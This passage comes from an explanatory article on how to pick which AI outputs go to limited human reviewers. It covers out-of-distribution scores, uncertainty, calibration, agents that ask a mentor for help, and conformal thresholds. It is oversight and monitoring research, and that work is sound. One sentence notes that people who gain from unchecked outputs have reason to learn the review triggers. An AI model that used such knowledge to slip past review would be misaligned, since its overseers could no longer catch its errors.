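# Sending scarce human review to the inputs a model's training data covers least

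## Reviewers, budgets and unfamiliar inputs

Many organisations use AI systems to handle large numbers of similar cases, such as medical scans, insurance claims or customers' questions, and ask people to check some of the outputs. Checking all of them would take about as much work as handling the cases by hand, so a rule has to pick which ones people check. Escalating a case means sending it to a human reviewer instead of letting the model's output stand. The trigger is the score and threshold that decide which cases to escalate. One intuitive proposal is to escalate the inputs that least resemble the model's training data, because a model learns from examples and its answers have little support where examples are scarce.

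### A hundred reviews for a thousand cases

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 80 of them wrong, and people have time to check 100, which is the review budget. If reviewers pick cases at random, they find 8 errors a day on average, since a tenth of the cases contains about a tenth of the errors. With a perfect ranking that puts every error first, they find all 80 and have 20 checks to spare. A useful method finds somewhere between 8 and 80 errors.

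Errors caught and errors left are two views of the same count. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the exact relation. Let π be the share of all outputs that are wrong, b the share that people review, and R the share of errors that the review catches. The error rate among the unreviewed outputs is then π(1 − R)/(1 − b). A method that catches 40 of the 80 errors leaves 0.08 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 4.4%, of the other 900 outputs wrong. Random review leaves 8% of them wrong, the same rate as before anyone looked. (All of this assumes that a reviewer who sees an error corrects it, which is generous.)

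### Why the training data covers some inputs thinly

Training coverage is the amount of training data that resembles a given input. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traces gaps in coverage to several causes. Some groups are rare in the world. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in a medical data set, even perfect sampling yields few examples of them. Sampling can also miss people. For example, a survey of teenage drug use that reaches only high-school students leaves out dropouts. And the population the system serves may differ from the one that supplied the data.

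For tables of records, Shahbazi and colleagues define training coverage as a count. An input has enough coverage if more than k training records represent it, with a rule of thumb for k of about 30. For images and free text, counting first requires a measure of similarity, so researchers use scores based on distance and density.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines two ways this can happen. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs x changes while the relation between input and correct answer, P(y|x), stays fixed. In semantic shift, the correct answer belongs to a category absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each: a vision system used at night encounters familiar categories in unfamiliar light, and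 a system that never learned the category "bicycle" encounters a bicycle. The difference matters for review because a classifier that must choose from a fixed list will get the bicycle wrong, but may well be right about a car at night. Most research on OOD detection aims to detect new categories, according to Yang, Zhou and colleagues in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

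People often treat an unfamiliar input, an uncertain model and a wrong answer as one thing. Each can occur without the other two.

Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment that isolates the effect of unfamiliarity. The training data consisted of random points from a picture of a cat, each labeled as inside or outside the cat's body. The experimenters deleted every point in a patch around one ear. Several kinds of classifier joined the two edges of the gap with a line, cutting off the ear, and missed 54% of the body points there, compared with less than 5% over the whole picture. When the experimenters instead deleted every point in a patch far from the cat's outline, performance in that patch stayed within about 4% of the overall figure, even though it was just as empty. The label is the same throughout this second patch, so interpolation works, and a model can be confident and right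 there about inputs unlike any it has seen.

A model can be uncertain about an input even when the input is familiar and the model's answer is correct. Suppose a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7, and the training set has hundreds of similar scrawls, half labeled 1 and half labeled 7. A good model might assign a 55% probability to 1, which is the digit the writer meant.

Language models make some errors with neither warning sign. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, took trivia questions that a model answered correctly on repeated tries and added a harmless preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model then answered some of them wrongly, and for 10% to 40% of these wrong answers, its certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The study used open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which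 is small by current standards, but the larger Gemma model did no better than the smaller one in this respect. A trigger based on low confidence would miss these confident errors.

Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or randomness in the case, like the scrawled digit, and more training examples of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data and shrinks as data accumulates. The line between them depends on how the problem is framed. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce the supposedly irreducible aleatoric uncertainty. For example, the scrawled digit may no longer be ambiguous if the rest of the postcode is visible.

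A common way to tell ambiguity from missing knowledge is to train several models and compare their predictions. If two models each give 50% to "1" and 50% to "7", they agree that the case is ambiguous. If one gives 100% to "1" and the other 100% to "7", the average is again 50–50, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models, which more data should resolve. Information theory makes this split exact, since the entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a term for disagreement. A single deployed language model has no other models to compare with. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the disagreement term is then zero, and missing knowledge is counted as ambiguity.

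Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are also strongly correlated in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and found rank correlations of 0.78 or higher for every method, so the two estimates carried nearly the same information. In the same benchmark, a score for distance from the training data was the best at detecting corrupted images, partly because it was tuned on the same corruptions, but it could not tell right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the vocabulary incoherent because the same two words stand for several different quantities, and it warns against treating a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy.

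The distinction still helps in deciding which inputs to send to a reviewer. A reviewer may read an ambiguous scrawl no better than the model does, and asking the sender would help more. But when the model lacks data, a person with the relevant experience may know the answer.

### From costs to a ranking

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Under Chow's rule, a case should go to a reviewer when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the cost of review. If p is the probability that the output is wrong, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review, this means escalating when pL > c, or p > c/L. If an error costs $50 and a review $5, the threshold is 10%. A case with a 30% chance of error has an expected loss of $15, so it goes to a reviewer. At a 4% chance the expected loss is $2, so the model's output stands.

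This form of the rule assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they err in 5% of cases, a review costs $5 plus an expected $2.50 for errors, and the threshold rises to 15%. Learning-to-defer methods estimate human error case by case.

Chow's rule doesn't limit the number of reviews. On a day when 240 of the 1,000 cases have an error probability above 10%, it sends all 240 to review, even though the staff can do only 100. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that with a fixed budget the best policy still escalates every case above a threshold, but the budget now sets that threshold. Reviewers start with the cases that have the highest expected loss and work down until the budget runs out. *PairAudit* (2026) defines its baseline for human review the same way, starting with the least confident predictions and stopping when the budget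 is reached.

If the hundredth case on the list has a 22% chance of error, then 22% is the day's threshold. With errors costing $50 each, the organisation is acting as if a review cost $11, more than twice its actual price, so it would gain from hiring more reviewers. When errors differ in cost, cases have to be ranked by pL, the probability of error times its cost, rather than by p alone. A 5% chance of a $1,000 error (an expected loss of $50) therefore ranks above a 40% chance of a $50 error (an expected loss of $20).

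Ranking cases also depends less on accurate probabilities than applying a probability threshold does. Gulati and Wunder observe that any strictly increasing transformation of a score selects the same cases, so halving every stated probability doesn't change the selection. By contrast, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule with fixed costs stops giving the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

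### Confidence scores and calibration

All of this requires an estimate of p. A confidence score is a system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability. A classifier produces a raw number for each possible answer, and the softmax function raises e to the power of each number and divides by the sum, which yields probabilities that add up to one. Raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1 become 84%, 11% and 4%, so the score is 0.84. The exponential makes high scores easy to reach, and doubling the raw numbers raises the score to 0.98.

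Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established this score as the baseline for later methods. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, which is absurd as a probability. But in 90% of random pairs of a real digit and a noise image, the digit had the higher score, so the score was still informative for ranking inputs.

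A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Lin and colleagues note that a constant prediction can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. In the running example, 920 of the 1,000 outputs are correct, so a system that reports 92% confidence for every case is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers who follow its scores find 8 errors, the same number as with random selection.

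Review triggers based on a model's outputs can catch fewer confident errors than random selection. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a test on financial questions in which reviewers could check 20% of the answers. Output-based triggers caught 7% to 25% of confident errors, while picking answers at random would have caught about 20%. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations caught 26% to 40%.

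### How researchers compare scores

The most common summary is the AUROC, which here is the probability that a score ranks a random error above a random correct prediction. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, the AUROC rises and falls with the share of errors caught, averaged over every budget from none of the cases to all of them. The AUROC therefore gives a budget of 800 reviews as much weight as a budget of 100.

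Two scores with the same AUROC can find very different numbers of errors on a fixed review budget. In an invented example, score A ranks 40 of the 80 errors at the very top and scatters the rest at random, while score B mixes all 80 evenly into the half of the correct outputs it rates more suspicious. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but 100 reviews find about 42 errors with score A and about 15 with score B. Gulati and Wunder found a smaller gap with a language model on school mathematics problems. They could not establish a difference in AUROC between two scores, but at a 5% review budget one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the other.

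Work on OOD detection often reports the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of ordinary inputs a detector flags when its threshold is loose enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones. Lower is better, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that an uninformative detector scores about 0.95. If the measure is applied to errors instead of unusual inputs in the running example, a rate of 0.30 means flagging 276 correct outputs to catch 76 errors, or 352 reviews in all. The rate would have to be under 3% to fit the budget. Interpreting a reported rate also requires knowing which inputs count as positives. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that some papers use the unusual inputs and others the ordinary ones, often without specifying which.

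The curve of error rate against automation rate, the share of cases decided without a person, is the closest match to the reviewers' problem. With 1,000 cases, a budget of 100 reviews fixes the automation rate at 90%, and the curve shows the error rate among the unchecked outputs. Many papers reduce the curve to the area beneath it, which brings back the problem with averages. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this area also gives too much weight to confident errors. At an automation rate of 1%, only ten outputs go out unchecked, so a single error makes the error rate 10%. The paper proposes dividing the number of unchecked errors by all cases instead of only the automated ones.

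The literature calls this the risk–coverage curve, because "coverage" is a common name for the automation rate. The same word also means training coverage, and in conformal prediction it means the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the correct one, here called conformal coverage. The three can come apart completely. A system may automate 90% of its cases and produce answer sets that contain the truth 95% of the time, while the training data holds nothing like the input at hand. (Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the word for yet another quantity, the probability that a language model gives to good responses.)

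### Four views of what should trigger review

Some researchers would send the inputs that lie far from the training data to human reviewers, much as Yang and colleagues want a self-driving car to hand over control when it meets a scene it has never seen. Others would accept an imperfect score and set its threshold on labelled cases to give the result a statistical guarantee. A third group would use past decisions to learn where people do better than the model, and defer to people in those cases. Sceptics distrust detectors of unfamiliar inputs altogether, because unfamiliarity and error are different things and a detector of one can miss the other.

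They disagree partly about the evidence. If thin training coverage does not predict errors, reviewers who follow it will find little more than the 8 errors a day they would find by chance. Scores and guarantees that work on familiar cases may fail when the inputs change, which is also when errors are likely to become more common. It is unclear how best to allocate 100 reviews when reviewers tire, make mistakes and learn the right answer only for the cases they open. Anyone who stands to gain from an unchecked output also has a reason to learn what triggers a review.

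## The case for escalating inputs far from the training data

People who want reviewers to see unfamiliar inputs first argue that a model has no reliable basis for an answer when its training data contains nothing similar, and that reviewers can't identify these cases from the model's confidence scores. If both claims are true, choosing cases by confidence score misses some of those that most need review, and escalation requires a separate measure of how far an input is from the training data.

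### Why confidence can be high far from the data

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, defend the first claim by treating prediction as a game against nature. Their example is a chatbot for weather questions whose users can type anything. The training data pairs weather questions with the right responses and contains nothing about, say, restaurant bookings. Whatever pattern the model extends to bookings, the truth could be the opposite. Liu and colleagues look for the prediction that minimises the worst possible loss, and for several common measures of loss it is

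p(y|x) = p(y|x, familiar) × P(familiar) + (1/K) × P(unfamiliar),

where K is the number of possible answers. In other words, trust the model inside its training domain and spread the probability evenly outside it. Suppose the chatbot has four possible answers and gives one of them 90%, but the input has only a 30% chance of belonging to the training domain. The corrected probability is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7, or 44.5%. A case with an apparent 10% chance of error now has a 55.5% chance, which puts it near the front of the reviewers' queue.

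This is a worst-case argument, so it doesn't show that models usually fail on unfamiliar inputs. In Shahbazi and colleagues' cat-picture experiment, classifiers did well in the empty patch far from the outline, but no one could confirm from the training data alone that the labels there matched those around it.

A proof supports the second claim. A standard classifier learns boundaries between answers, and its confidence grows with distance from those boundaries. An input can lie far from a boundary because it is a clear example of its kind, or because it is far from all the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, a very common type that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into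 finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the leading answer's raw score and the others grows in proportion to the distance travelled. With two possible answers, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, and a lead of 10 gives more than 99.99%. Under a mild condition on the weights, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction.

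Neither rescaling the raw scores by a constant nor rejecting low-confidence outputs fixes this. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working only on the classifier's output can detect these inputs, and they want a human doctor to check the diagnosis when a medical system receives one. However, the theorem concerns inputs that can move away without bound, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum, although the paper cites several reports of high confidence on strange images. It also doesn't cover radial basis function networks, in which each unit responds only to inputs near a stored training example. Hein and colleagues prove that such a network's confidence becomes nearly uniform across classes far from the data.

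### Density and Mahalanobis distance

Measuring how unfamiliar an input is requires a space where inputs with similar content are close together. Pixel values work poorly because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes most of them but not the content. Most methods instead use the network's features, the list of numbers z that it computes just before its answer.

One approach is to fit a probability density to the training features and treat low density as unfamiliar. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) does this after ordinary training. A single pass over the training data yields a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c for each class c, and the density is a weighted sum of bell-shaped Gaussian distributions, one per class:

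q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where π_c is the weight of class c. The unfamiliarity score is −log q(z), the negative log-likelihood, and *probly* (2026) still describes the method in these terms. The softmax output stays in use as a separate measure of ambiguity. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 can then have a high density and an uncertain softmax, while a picture of a shoe can have a low density whatever the softmax gives. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) computes the density separately for each pixel of an image, which could show a reviewer which part of the picture is unfamiliar.

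Within a single Gaussian, the log density falls in proportion to the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean,

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean in units of the data's own spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. One point is 2 units from the mean along the first feature, and another is 2 units from it along the second. Both have a Euclidean distance of 2, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2/2 = 1 and 2/0.5 = 4, the number of standard deviations each is from the mean. The Gaussian density at the second point is about 1,800 times lower than at the first.

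Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a widely used score. They compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together, then take the closest class:

M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the feature list. Since the score is a negative squared distance, the two points above would get −1 and −16. In one test, the network had learned ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers. With thresholds that let 95% of ordinary images through, the maximum softmax probability caught 32% of the house numbers and the basic Mahalanobis score 55%. A full version, which nudges each input slightly before scoring it and combines scores from several layers, caught 96%. So the distance did help, but about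 two-thirds of the improvement came from the additions.

The Mahalanobis score seems to add information that the classifier's confidence lacks. When *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) ignored the classes and fitted one Gaussian to all the training features, detection was almost as good as with the classes.

### Distance to the nearest examples

The Gaussian shape is an assumption, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features fail a statistical test for it. Their alternative needs no assumed shape. They scale each feature list to length one, measure its distance to every training example, and use the distance to the k-th closest,

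r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

One nearest-neighbor detector, trained on 50,000 images, scores an input by its distance to the 50th-closest training image, so a few odd training images cannot make a strange input look familiar. The threshold for flagging an input can be chosen using only ordinary data, and is typically set so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. With 1,000 ordinary cases a day, that setting would still flag 50 of them, using half of a 100-case daily review budget.

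Sun and colleagues compared the two distances on the same network and five collections of unfamiliar images. On average, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29% of the images and the Mahalanobis score missed 38%, but results varied widely between collections. The Mahalanobis score missed only 9% of the house numbers, against 28% for nearest neighbours, and 84% of the photographs of places, against 48%. Which score works better therefore depends on the kind of unfamiliar input, which an organisation can't know in advance.

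The features matter as well as the formula. When Sun and colleagues trained the network to place images of the same class close together, the average misses fell to 11% for nearest neighbours and 17% for a Mahalanobis method. Liu and colleagues state what features need for distances to be meaningful. If h(x) is the feature list, then for any two inputs

L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖,

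where the distance between inputs reflects their meaning. The upper limit stops trivial differences from growing large in the features. The lower limit stops the network from giving different things the same features, which is a real danger, since a network that only has to separate cats from dogs gains nothing by keeping tractors apart from both. If a tractor ends up with the features of a cat, every score computed from those features will rate it as familiar. Liu and colleagues constrain the network's weights during training to keep distances roughly intact, and they replace the output layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) repeats the argument and notes that a typical deep network offers no guarantee of this property.

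### Disagreement within an ensemble

Ensembles avoid the need to define distance. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data but from different random starting points. Training pulls the networks' predictions together where there are examples. Elsewhere little constrains them, so they can differ. If p_m is the prediction of network m and p_E is the average over all M networks, the disagreement is

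Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p_E), with KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)].

For two networks that answer 90–10 and 10–90, this comes to about 0.74. (Dividing the sum by the number of networks gives the disagreement term in the entropy split described earlier.)

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. Averaging more networks made the predictions for letters less certain. The networks' predictions differed least for the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and more for letters that look unlike any digit. A measure of unfamiliarity should behave this way, although the networks had no correct answer available for "I" or any other letter.

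Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports that its density score matches ensembles in several settings with a single network. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. In the cat-picture experiment, several kinds of classifier cut off the missing ear in much the same way, so comparing their answers would have revealed little about most of the error.

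### Heaven, Hell and a mentor

A score can identify unfamiliar inputs, but asking people about them may not be enough to keep a system safe. Theorists have studied whether it is for agents that act repeatedly in an unfamiliar environment where some mistakes are permanent.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the basic difficulty as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Trying an action to find out may trap the agent in Hell, and avoiding it may mean missing Heaven. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because any method that does well in one world does badly in the world with the two actions swapped.

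Most learning theory assumes that every error is recoverable. Some models reset the agent periodically. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent trapped where every action is equally bad counts as a success. Neither assumption suits surgery or driving, where an error can be permanent. A mentor who knows which action is safe can prevent such an error with one answer, but the agent must ask rarely enough to be useful.

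Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave an early guarantee of this kind. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how its advisor behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis. It hands the decision to the advisor whenever any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take the planned action. If the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, the number of delegations grows roughly with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon sixteen times as long roughly doubles the number. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

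*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the finite list of states. Its agent considers the most probable models of the world, which together account for, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan that does best under the worst of them. It tends to defer when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this pessimistic estimate. The probability of deferring falls to zero over time, and the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. With suitable settings, the agent also has an arbitrarily high probability of never being the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if its designers never listed that event as dangerous. However, nobody can compute the agent's beliefs in general.

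### Asking when there is no precedent nearby

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use similarity between situations instead of beliefs about whole worlds. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x_t and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) of an action y_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. This product can be low even when the average payoff is high. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without catastrophe.

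Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as T grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The central assumption is local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

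where L is a constant. Applying the mentor's answer from one case to another changes the chance of safety by at most L times the distance between them. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray, where advice about a 3 mm spot should nearly always hold for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would hold only with a description of the spots that places those two far apart.

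Similarity alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove that in general, any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T can face a world where the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause catastrophe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and sets the right action for each one independently, so knowing the answer for one section doesn't help with the others. Each wrong guess adds little risk, but there are too many sections to ask about and the small risks add up. To rule this out, the positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough that an ordinary algorithm could learn the policy if mistakes were harmless.

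The algorithm then works as follows:

1. A default policy, which learns from the mentor's answers so far, proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the closest earlier case in which it asked for help as unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action.
3. If that case lies within a distance ε, the agent follows the default policy. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer as a new precedent.
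4. Now and then the agent also asks at random, which keeps the default policy learning.

The second step is stricter than the scores described above, which don't account for the decisions made in earlier cases. Suppose a new insurance claim closely resembles fifty old ones, all of which the mentor rejected. A nearest-neighbour score rates the claim as familiar. But if the default policy would approve it, the algorithm sends the claim to the mentor because there is no nearby precedent for approval.

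The guarantee comes from limiting the number of mistakes and the loss from each. The default policy makes few mistakes because the mentor's policy is learnable. A mistake made without asking causes a loss of at most Lε, because the mentor took the same action in a case no more than ε away. A smaller ε reduces the loss per mistake but requires more precedents, and the proof uses a value at which total regret approaches zero while the number of questions grows more slowly than T.

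### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe could be useless. In the 2024 model, the agent's performance also never depends on the situations its earlier actions led to. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to environments where actions determine which situations arise next, some changes are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would earn from the same starting point minus the agent's total, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has almost the maximum possible regret.

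The algorithm needs no change. The proof separates the loss from being in worse situations than the mentor from the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's own situation. It treats a step that leads away from the mentor's likely future as a kind of catastrophe, so the earlier guarantee limits how far the two histories drift apart. Reward regret is then at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret, and since the latter shrinks as T grows, the product grows more slowly than T. Both regret and questions grow roughly as

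T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

### What the proof needs

The agent must find the exact distance to the nearest relevant precedent, though it doesn't need to know L or have an explicit description of the situation. Plaut and colleagues (2025) compare this to having a perfect OOD detector, which they call a major open problem. The scores in use are far from perfect. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, missed 48% of the place photographs. If a score is small for a case that is far from any relevant precedent, the agent acts without asking, and the loss from a mistake can exceed Lε.

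The mentor has to be available at every step and answer before the agent acts. The mentor need not be perfect, but the guarantee is only relative to the mentor's performance. The guarantee also assumes that the mentor decides the case, whereas many reviewers check an answer a model has already given. Cohen and Hutter point out that someone who would never take a dangerous course of action may still fail to recognise one when a machine proposes it.

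The number of dimensions, n, has to be small because precedents must cover the space of situations. Halving ε multiplies the number of precedents required by about 2ⁿ, which is 2 in one dimension and 1,024 in ten. The table shows the formula for the growth in questions applied to a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Questions in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
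| 1 | 0.750 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 0.955 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 934,000 |
| 512 | 0.999 | 987,000 |

The last row matches the length of the feature lists in one of the image networks that Sun and colleagues tested. These are worst-case limits. Real inputs may occupy only a small part of such a space, so an agent could ask far less often, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues (2025) describe the growth as barely slower than linear when n is large. They suggest that starting with existing data instead of none could improve the result considerably.

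### Slow growth is not a daily budget

Even in favourable conditions, the total number of questions can grow more slowly than time and still exceed what reviewers can answer each day. If the formula gave an exact running count, the operation with 1,000 cases and 100 reviews a day would face 178 questions on the first day in one dimension, and the daily number would drop below 100 on the fourth day. In ten dimensions, it would face about 730 questions on the first day, and the daily number wouldn't fall to 100 until the system had handled more than 10²¹ cases.

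The theorem also allows questions to arrive in bursts. An agent that starts without precedents has to ask about most of its early cases. If the organisation later opens in a new country or adds a product, the agent receives inputs unlike its precedents and has to ask far more often again.

The algorithm fixes the distance ε and lets the number of questions vary, but a fixed review budget determines the distance threshold, as it determines the threshold in Chow's rule. If reviewers can take 100 cases a day and 240 unfamiliar ones arrive, they can review the 100 farthest from the training data. The other 140 go out without a precedent or a mentor's answer, so the theorem gives no limit on how much harm a mistake in any of them could do.

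## The case for thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Measuring distance from the training data requires access to that data, or at least to features that make distances meaningful. An organisation that rents a language model from another company may have neither. Some researchers think it can instead set aside cases with known correct answers, look at how a score behaves on them, and choose the review threshold so that the error rate stays below a target, however poor the model or the score. This method doesn't require modelling the training data, but it does require labelled cases that resemble future ones.

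### Split conformal prediction

Most of these methods build on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed in the late 1990s. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of plausible answers and guarantees a minimum conformal coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

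1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model did not train on. These are the calibration set.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly, such as one minus the model's probability for y.
3. Compute the score of the correct answer in each calibration case.
4. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q̂. Here α is the acceptable share of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up.
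5. For a new input, include every answer whose score is at most q̂.

With 99 calibration scores and a 10% error target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.75, the set includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 25%. An insurance claim that the model rates 80% "approve", 15% "reject" and 5% "investigate" gets a set with one answer, and a claim it rates 50%, 40% and 10% gets a set with two.

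The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. Imagine lining up the 99 calibration scores and the score of the new case's correct answer, from smallest to largest. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. Whenever it is, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, and the set contains the correct answer. (If the inputs change after calibration, the argument no longer holds.)

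This reasoning holds regardless of the model's quality. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid sets, because the sets would contain enough random answers to include the right one 90% of the time. A bad score makes the sets too large to be useful, but they remain valid.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets an organisation might have drawn. An organisation that draws one set of 99 cases will typically get conformal coverage between 84% and 95%. With 1,000 cases the range narrows to between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many.

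### Escalating sets with more than one answer

The simplest review rule accepts the output when the set contains exactly one answer and sends the case to a reviewer otherwise. The reviewer also gets the set as a shortlist.

The error rate among the unreviewed outputs can be higher than α, however. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out the exact rate for problems with two possible answers. A set with both answers always contains the truth and an empty set never does, so the remaining misses must all be in the single-answer sets:

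error rate among single-answer sets = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-answer sets).

Suppose α is 10% and there are two possible answers. Out of 1,000 cases, 600 get a set with one answer, 400 get a set with both, and none get an empty set. About 100 sets omit the correct answer, all among the 600 cases that nobody reviews, so the error rate there is about 16.7%. With more than two possible answers, some of the larger sets can also omit the correct one, so dividing 100 by 600 gives an upper limit.

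When a case is escalated, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a set with two answers as a sign that the case is ambiguous, and an empty set as a sign that it is novel and fits no answer well. The second interpretation depends on the score. If the score for an answer is the distance to the nearest training example with that answer, an empty set means that the training data has no similar examples, which is close to the trigger that advocates of distance measures want. But if the score is one minus the model's probability and the threshold is 0.3, a claim that the model rates 55% "approve" and 45% "reject" gets an empty set even if the training data contains many similar claims.

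*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) applies a similar rule to pathology slides, on which an AI model labels each cell by type. An unreviewed cell can get a wrong label only if its set of possible types leaves out the true one, so limiting these misses also limits wrong labels. Because cell types vary across a slide, experts label a random 10% of each batch, and the system uses those labels to adjust its threshold. In tests on pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, wrong automatic labels stayed below 10% of all cells, and up to 70% of cells skipped expert review.

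### A test on debating language models

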